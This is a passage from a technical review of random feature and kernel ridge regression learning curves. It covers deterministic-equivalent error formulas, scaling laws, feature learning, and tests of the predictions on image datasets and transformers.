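T_2 = Σ ψ_k²/(ψ_k + ν)²,

χ = (Σ ψ_k/(ψ_k + ν)²)/(p − T_2),

U = T²/(np) + (p/n)(1 − T/p)²·T_2/(p − T_2).

The variance and bias are

variance = τ²U/(1 − U),

bias = Σ β_k²(1 + χψ_k)(ν/(ψ_k + ν))²/(1 − U).

The fraction ν/(ψ_k + ν) is the share of component k that the fit misses because of shrinkage. The term with χ adds the error from drawing only p random features, and vanishes as p goes to infinity. Dividing by 1 − U accounts for the finite number of samples.

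If p < n and the penalty tends to zero, T tends to p and the formula reduces to

error = (n·E_p + τ²p)/(n − p),

where E_p is the lowest error that p random features could reach with unlimited data. The left half of the double descent curve therefore has the same form for every spectrum. At n = p the error grows like 1/√κ, so cutting a small penalty by a factor of 100 makes the peak about ten times higher.

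For the example of MNIST's size, inserting the blocks of eigenvalues for spherical inputs into the formula gives an error of 0.82F_2². This is close to the answer for ℓ = 2, but the calculation does not require choosing ℓ.

The theorem bounds the difference between the true error, averaged over label noise, and the formula by a multiple of

(n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2)) × (the formula's value),

up to logarithmic factors, if the eigenvalues fall regularly and the penalty is not too small. Because the bound is relative, it stays informative even when the error itself falls faster than n^(−1/2).

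The guarantee is weak in practice because the full bound contains the factor (log p)^(7/2)/√p. Even with every constant set to 1, this factor falls below 1 only at about two billion features. Simulations agree with the formula at far smaller sizes, such as 500 samples of synthetic data, so the bound is probably very loose.

Using the formula also requires the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which are usually unknown. For p = ∞, *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves guarantees for generalised cross-validation, which avoids this requirement by estimating the test error from the training data alone. The method divides the training error by (1 − T/n)². An estimate of T, the trace of K_n(K_n + κI)⁻¹, comes from the kernel table K_n. Users can choose the penalty that minimises the estimated test error, which includes the noise in a fresh label.

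### The condition on the eigenfunctions

Dropping d from the formula comes at the price of a strong assumption. Let Φ(x) be the infinite vector with entries √ψ_k·e_k(x), and Σ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. For every fixed matrix A without negative eigenvalues and with finite Tr(ΣA), Defilippis and colleagues assume that

P(|ΦᵀAΦ − Tr(ΣA)| ≥ t·‖Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2)‖_F) ≤ C·exp(−t/C),

with one constant C for all A. They assume the same for the corresponding functions of the weights. They call this condition restrictive and acknowledge that many nonlinear settings violate it.

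A matrix A of rank one shows how restrictive it is. The condition then requires

P(|h(x)² − 1| ≥ t) ≤ C·exp(−t/C)

for every combination h of eigenfunctions with mean square 1. Suppose the inputs have a continuous distribution and the eigenfunctions can approximate any function. Then h can be close to a function that equals 1/√ε on an event of probability ε and zero elsewhere. Its square is 1/ε with probability ε, which is far more than C·exp(−1/(Cε)) once ε is small. No kernel that can approximate every function of such inputs therefore meets the condition exactly. It suits models that are linear in well-behaved coordinates much better than it suits networks with a general activation.

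As stated, the theorem does not cover the standard spherical model, although its formula reproduces the known limits for that model. Defilippis and colleagues expect that the method of *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, which treats the leading eigenfunctions separately from the rest, would allow a weaker condition that covers inputs and weights on spheres and hypercubes. However, that paper describes its own assumptions as hard to verify.

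Researchers have checked weaker conditions of this kind for some infinitely wide models, one setting at a time. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) proves hypercontractivity and the other requirements for its kernel. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) likewise has to establish concentration for its data before using the deterministic equivalent.

### How few features are enough

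Exact errors make it possible to ask how small p can be before accuracy suffers. Researchers usually answer this for power laws:

ψ_k = k^(−α) and β_k² = k^(−1−2αr).

The capacity α > 1 describes how fast the eigenvalues fall, and the source r describes how easy the target is for the kernel to learn. The target lies in the kernel's function space when r > 1/2 but not when r < 1/2.

The power laws in the earlier weak-to-strong example have α = 2 and r = 1/2, and the best achievable error is of order n^(−2/3). With p features and unlimited data, T(ν) = p gives ν ≈ (π/(2p))², and E_p is of order p^(−2), up to a logarithmic factor. Label noise adds about τ²p/n if p is much smaller than n. These two terms are of the same order when p³ is of order n, so n^(1/3) features are enough to reach the n^(−2/3) rate. If p grew as a smaller power of n, E_p alone would exceed n^(−2/3).

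For the same error rate, Rudi and Rosasco required n^(2/3) features. With a million samples, this is 10,000 features compared with 100, up to constants. Their number was an upper bound, which they could lower only by drawing the features from a distribution adapted to the problem. Defilippis and colleagues show that fewer features are enough even without adapting the distribution. But Rudi and Rosasco's result applies much more widely, because it does not assume exact power laws or the concentration condition.

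The constants are large enough to matter. The table gives the errors from the formula, in units of 10⁻⁴, for n = 10⁶ samples, noise variance 1 and κ = n^(1/3) = 100.

| Features | Bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

With 100 features the error is ten times that of the infinite model, and even unlimited data would reduce it only to 11.6. The exponents also omit a log p factor, which appears in the bias when r is exactly 1/2. For this spectrum, about a thousand features would be a sensible choice.

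Harder targets need more features. With α = 2 and r = 1/4, E_p falls only as 1/p, so balancing it against p/n gives √n features and an error of order n^(−1/2). At this p, the penalty doesn't need tuning, because any smaller penalty achieves the same rate. With many more features, the model needs a penalty to limit the variance.

### Neural scaling laws

Similar power laws appear in large trained networks. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) reviews the work on these laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer language model's loss falls as a power of the number of parameters and of the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, with both exponents below about 0.1. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as the sum of a constant, a power of the number of parameters and a power of the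 number of tokens. Developers use such fits to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

Random feature models produce the same kind of curve. Bahri and colleagues in 2021 and Maloney and colleagues in 2022 studied linear random features of Gaussian inputs whose covariance has eigenvalues that fall like k^(−α). Their targets have random coefficients of equal size in every input direction, which fixes 2αr = α − 1. Defilippis and colleagues' formula includes this model as a special case, and without label noise its error is of order

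p^(−(α−1)) if p is much smaller than n, and n^(−(α−1)) if n is much smaller than p.

An exponent of 0.1 would correspond to α = 1.1, which means the spectrum falls very slowly. Each doubling of the data would then reduce the error by only 7 per cent.

The exponent α − 1 applies to whichever of n and p is the bottleneck. Increasing the other also reduces the error, but Bahri and colleagues argued that the error's excess over its limiting value then shrinks in inverse proportion to the quantity being increased, whatever the spectrum.

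Atanasov and colleagues let the target's coefficients follow their own power law, so that α and r vary independently. Using free probability, a theory of large random matrices, they obtained rates that match those of Defilippis and colleagues. They also found that too few features can slow learning even when p is far larger than n. With α = 2, r = 1, noiseless labels and a very small penalty, the error of an infinitely wide model falls like n^(−4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With p = n² features, it falls only like n^(−3), because the randomness of the features adds a term that shrinks more slowly.

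These theories explain how power laws in the data become power laws in the error, but not where α and r come from. Both depend on the input distribution, the target and the initial kernel, none of which change when the output coefficients are trained. A network that learns its features can change its kernel. Vyas and colleagues found that networks can improve with data at a faster rate than their tangent kernels, which is evidence that this change matters. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar result for computing budgets, in which fixed-kernel networks followed the predicted scaling laws but did worse than networks that learned features.

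### When feature learning changes the exponent

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the random feature model by letting its features change. Each of the p features starts as a random combination of the kernel's eigenfunctions. Gradient descent then trains these combinations along with the output coefficients, using fresh data at every step. A parameter sets how fast the features change, and setting it to zero gives back the random feature model.

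After t steps, if the target is hard for the initial kernel (r < 1/2), the main terms in the error are

t^(−2r) + p^(−2αr) with fixed features,

t^(−4r/(1+2r)) + p^(−2αr) with trained features.

When r is close to zero, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent of t. When r = 1/4, it raises the exponent from 1/2 to 2/3, so reducing the time-dependent term to 0.01 takes about 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. When r > 1/2, feature learning does not change the exponents.

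A rough calculation explains the difference. When both layers train, larger weights make the kernel larger, and a larger kernel speeds up learning. A hard target has an infinite norm in the kernel's function space, so the weights keep growing as the model fits more of it. By the time a fixed-feature model would have trained for s steps, the fitted function's norm is of order s^((1−2r)/2). If the kernel grows in proportion to this norm, then

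ds/dt ≈ s^((1−2r)/2), and so s ≈ t^(2/(1+2r)).

Replacing t by s in t^(−2r) gives the new exponent. An easy target has a finite norm, so the kernel stops growing and training speeds up by only a constant factor.

Feature learning also changes the best way to divide computation between p and t. Suppose the total computation is C = p × t, with α = 2 and r = 1/4. A fixed-feature model should then increase t like p², and its error falls like C^(−1/3). With trained features, t should grow only like p^1.5, and the error falls like C^(−0.4), so halving it takes 5.7 times the computation instead of 8 times. Bordelon and colleagues point out that r < 1/2 is more typical of real datasets, so feature learning may help in most cases. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, it also gave a faster power law on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

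The model probably understates what feature learning can do. Training changes the relative weight of the p initial features but not the space they span, so the exponent of p stays the same. The model is also linear in the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) analyses scaling laws for feature learning in nonlinear networks.

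## Do the formulas predict errors on real data and for trained networks?

The deterministic equivalent requires the kernel's eigenvalues ψ_k and the target's coefficients β_k. Neither is known for photographs, so researchers have to measure or approximate them. Several groups have done this and report close agreement with experiments. Some of their tests compare the formula with the error of random feature or kernel models on real data. Others compare it with the error of networks that train their first layer, which the formula could fail to predict even if it is accurate for random feature and kernel models.

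### Random features on real images

Defilippis and colleagues tested their formula on Fashion-MNIST with n = 300 training images, the activation erf and Gaussian weights. They varied the number of features and the penalty, and the simulated errors agreed closely with the formula. To get the formula's inputs, they computed a table of kernel values for all pairs among 10,000 images, averaging over 10,000 random weight vectors. They used the table's eigenvalues, divided by 10,000, as the ψ_k. Each eigenvector contains the values of one eigenfunction on the 10,000 images, and they multiplied these values by the labels and averaged the products to get β_k.

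The theorem's concentration condition is unlikely to hold for clothing images, so this result suggests that the formula is accurate well beyond the conditions its proof assumes. The result is less impressive as a forecast, because the formula uses 10,000 labelled images to predict the error of a model trained on 300. Anyone with that many labels could train the model on 300 images and measure the error on the rest.

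Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, ran a similar test on MNIST, using ridge regression on 1,953 random features to classify digits as odd or even. Their formula needs only the covariance matrix of the features, the average product of each feature with the label, and the mean squared label, all of which they estimated from the full 70,000 images. The predicted curve matched the measured one, including the double descent peak. With squared loss, only the covariances matter, and Loureiro and colleagues point out that the spectra of these matrices behave alike for a broad class of distributions.

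The formula is reliable with measured inputs only when n, the number of training images, is well below the number of images used to measure those inputs. A table of kernel values for N images has N eigenvectors, which together fit all N labels exactly. Without a regularisation penalty, the formula's predicted error therefore falls to zero as n approaches N, although the real model still makes mistakes on new images. Loureiro and colleagues also saw their predictions diverge from the measurements as n approached 70,000.

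Extrapolating a measured spectrum is also risky. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed eigenvalues from increasing numbers of images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The eigenvalues converged slowly, so a power law fitted at one sample size may not describe the true spectrum. Wei and colleagues had more success with generalised cross-validation, which estimates test error without using the true spectrum. Its estimates were accurate over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties for kernel regression on the tangent features of residual networks, both randomly initialised and pretrained. They prove that the method works whenever a standard law of random matrix theory holds, so its accuracy is indirect evidence for the theory. But it requires fitting the model first, so it cannot predict the error at an untried sample size.

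Wei and colleagues also found that the norm of the fitted coefficient vector grew faster than √n, even as test error fell. They conclude that real targets have an effectively infinite norm in the kernel's function space. Guarantees that assume a finite norm, such as Rudi and Rosasco's, therefore do not apply to these tasks, and bounds that increase with the fitted norm can get worse as the model improves.

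### A spectrum from the covariance matrix

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, predict the spectrum instead of measuring it. Let γ_1, γ_2, … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the inputs, in decreasing order, and let z_i be the input's coordinate along the i-th eigenvector, scaled to variance 1. They consider kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product, which include K for Gaussian weights and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. If all inputs have the same length, such a kernel is a power series,

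K(x, x′) = Σ c_k⟨x, x′⟩^k/k!.

Karkada and colleagues propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials,

h_(k_1)(z_1) · h_(k_2)(z_2) · …, with eigenvalue c_k · γ_1^(k_1) · γ_2^(k_2) · …,

where k is the sum of the exponents k_1, k_2, …. Apart from the factor c_k, each eigenvalue is a monomial in the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. They call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz.

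The idea is easiest to see with a single Gaussian input x of variance γ and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2σ²)). This kernel is the inner product of two feature lists of the form

exp(−x²/(2σ²)) · (1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²), …).

If σ² is much larger than γ, the exponential factor is close to 1 and each feature is much smaller than the one before it. The leading eigenfunction is nearly constant, and the next is nearly proportional to x. The third comes from x² with its constant part subtracted, because eigenfunctions must be uncorrelated. This gives x² − γ, which is h_2 up to scale and has eigenvalue (γ/σ²)². Each further degree multiplies the eigenvalue by another γ/σ².

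Karkada and colleagues prove the ansatz for Gaussian data in two limits: a very wide Gaussian kernel, and coefficients c_k that fall very quickly. For images, the ansatz is a hypothesis to test.

The ansatz predicts that when some directions vary much more than others, a kernel can learn a cubic function of a high-variance direction before a linear function of a low-variance one. On a sphere, by contrast, a kernel learns all linear functions before any quadratic one. If γ_i/σ² = 0.1/i², the function h_3(z_1) has eigenvalue 0.001, relative to that of the constant function. Only 13 functions have larger eigenvalues: the constant, nine linear functions and three quadratic ones. Solving T(ν) = n shows that about 25 noiseless samples are enough for the model to learn half of h_3(z_1). With equal variance in 1,000 dimensions, learning the same cubic takes on the order of a billion samples.

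### Predicted learning curves

To predict a learning curve, Karkada and colleagues also need the target's coefficients, which they estimate from 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 polynomials. On Gaussian data, they could estimate each coefficient by averaging the product of the labels and the corresponding polynomial. On images, the polynomials are slightly correlated, so averaging counts some of the target twice. They therefore remove from each polynomial its overlap with the earlier ones. The resulting coefficients do not depend on the kernel, so they need to be estimated only once.

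They tested the predictions on three image collections:

- CIFAR-5m contains over five million images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10.
- SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet-32 contains varied photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

The tasks with real labels included telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even from odd digits in SVHN. On ImageNet-32, Karkada and colleagues predicted how many samples a kernel needs to learn various polynomials of the image to an error of 0.5. The predictions closely matched the measurements, in constant factors as well as growth rates. They show the agreement in graphs, so the size of the remaining errors is hard to state precisely.

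Replacing the measured covariance with equal variance in every direction made the predicted curves clearly wrong, so formulas for inputs spread evenly over a sphere are a poor guide to images. Diagonalising a kernel matrix for 25,000 images instead gave predictions that worsened as n approached 25,000, a problem the ansatz does not have.

The method predicts the kernel's spectrum but not the target function, so it still needs measured labels. It also covers only the kernel limit, and none of these tests combines the predicted spectrum with a finite number of random features.

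### Three causes of failure

The ansatz fails for a narrow kernel because the features in the power series no longer shrink quickly. In a synthetic test with γ_1 ≈ 0.83, the predictions failed once the width σ of a Gaussian kernel fell to about 1. At that width, each extra factor of z_1 reduces the eigenvalue by less than a fifth.

The formulas are less accurate for kernels that are not smooth when the data have a low effective dimension. Karkada and colleagues define the effective dimension as (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i², which equals d when all directions have the same variance. For CIFAR-5m it is only about 9, although each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The squared length of a Gaussian input with this effective dimension has a standard deviation of 47 per cent of its mean, so treating all inputs as equally long is a crude approximation. The predictions remain accurate for the Gaussian kernel, but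 not for the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ) or the ReLU kernels. For the Laplace kernel, an effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough. Karkada and colleagues often raised it to such values by partly evening out the variances, and they also rescaled the images to the same length. Their good results for these kernels therefore apply to preprocessed images.

Another problem is that the power series coefficients for the Laplace and ReLU kernels grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues eventually rise with the degree. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by cutting the series off, usually between degrees 5 and 10.

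The third cause is data that are too far from Gaussian. Agreement was best for CIFAR-10, followed by SVHN, MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics. For the mushroom table, the predicted eigenvalues were wrong but still followed the general trend. The theory works better for complex images than for simple ones because the leading coordinates of complex images are closer to Gaussian. Karkada and colleagues give no precise test of whether data are Gaussian enough, so a user can only inspect histograms of these coordinates and compare predictions with a few measured errors.

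### Features taken from a trained network

A common way to apply the formulas to trained networks is to freeze all layers except the last and refit that layer by ridge regression. Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on all of Fashion-MNIST to separate clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it. They then refitted the last layer, which takes 2,352 features as input, on subsets of the images. Their formula matched the training and test errors for features taken at several stages of training.

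Over 200 epochs of training, the rank of the feature covariance matrix fell from 2,352 to 380, which left the features varying in only 380 directions. With almost no penalty, the test error peaks when the number of samples n reaches the rank, so training moved the peak from about 2,352 samples to about 380.

The formula did not predict this drop in rank, because the covariance matrix of the trained features was an input and already contained the effects of training. Any other features with the same covariances and the same average products with the labels would have given the same predicted curve, however they were produced. The match therefore shows that ridge regression on the last layer behaves as the theory predicts, but not how the features arose. Loureiro and colleagues also trained the network on the full dataset, including the test images, so the measured error is not the original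 network's error on unseen images.

Defilippis and colleagues made a similar comparison on synthetic data with a linear target. They trained the first layer of a network with 8,000 ReLU neurons for different numbers of gradient steps, then refitted the output layer. They computed the formula's inputs from the trained weights, so they again measured the effect of training rather than predicting it. Their theorem does not cover this case because the weight vectors are no longer independent after training.

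As in other tests of Gaussian replacement, Loureiro and colleagues' formula sometimes failed when the loss or the error measure changed. For the Fashion-MNIST network, it gave the right squared error but the wrong share of misclassified images. It also failed for logistic regression that separated animals from other objects in grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. It did work for logistic regression on artificial images from a generative network, with labels supplied by another network, so success on realistic-looking artificial data is not a reliable sign of success on real data.

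Wei and colleagues used larger networks, with up to 101 layers. The table compares the classification errors, in per cent, of fully fine-tuned networks with those of regression on the pretrained network's tangent features or last-layer features.

| Network | Dataset | Last-layer features | Tangent features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
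| ResNet-50 | Flowers-102 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-101 | Food-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |

Regression on tangent features comes within 1.4 to 6 percentage points of fine-tuning. Cross-validation estimates the error of that regression, not of the fine-tuned network, so even a perfect estimate would leave this gap unexplained. Wei and colleagues also compared pretrained features with those of randomly initialised networks. The spectrum of the pretrained features fell more slowly, which on its own would make learning harder, but the target was much better aligned with their leading eigenfunctions. Pretraining therefore improved the alignment, but the theory does not explain how.

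### The order in which networks learn

A stronger test is to predict something about a network before training it. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, each to fit a single polynomial of Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images. They used a scaling in which the first layer learns features, and confirmed that its weights concentrated on the directions that the target depends on. They then counted the training steps needed to reduce the error to 0.1.

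The networks learned the polynomials in the order of their predicted eigenvalues ψ. Training time grew like ψ^(−1/2), whereas in nearly lazy networks it grew like ψ^(−1), as kernel theory predicts. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller therefore takes 100 times as long to learn with feature learning and 10,000 times as long without it. The square root would be expected if the kernel grows during training in proportion to the norm of the fitted function, as in the rough calculation for scaling laws. A polynomial with mean square 1 has norm ψ^(−1/2), so this growth would raise the speed of learning from ψ to ψ^(1/2).

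The spectrum of the initial kernel can thus be informative about a network that learns features, even though the kernel's error formula does not apply to it. The evidence covers only training time, with a fresh batch at each step, on targets that are single polynomials. It does not show how such a network's test error falls with the number of samples, which the random feature formulas describe.

### Transformers and language models

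*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) extends this approach to transformers. In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. Here, each input contains several example pairs (x_i, y_i) from a noisy linear function and a new point x whose label the model has to predict. The training data use only a limited set of linear functions. A model can memorise this set and pick the function that best fits the examples, or estimate the function from the examples, which also works for new functions.

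The estimate is roughly proportional to Σ y_i⟨x_i, x⟩, a polynomial of degree 3 in the entries of the input. Memorising requires higher degrees, and a kernel learns low degrees first, so it generalises to new functions before it memorises the training set. In one experiment, a random feature network trained on four well-chosen functions in three dimensions generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise them after a billion samples.

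The theory also predicts that memorisation depends on how far the set of training functions departs from a Gaussian distribution, because the higher-degree terms depend on that departure. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 functions with the same mean and covariance but different fourth cumulants, a statistic that is zero for a Gaussian. Reducing the fourth cumulant delayed memorisation, and setting it to zero prevented memorisation for the whole training run. This confirms a prediction about the order of events in a network that can learn features, not about the network's error.

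No comparable test on natural language seems to exist yet. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for a language model's loss as the training data grow, but it assumes that the error in each component follows kernel ridge regression, so it does not test the kernel theory.
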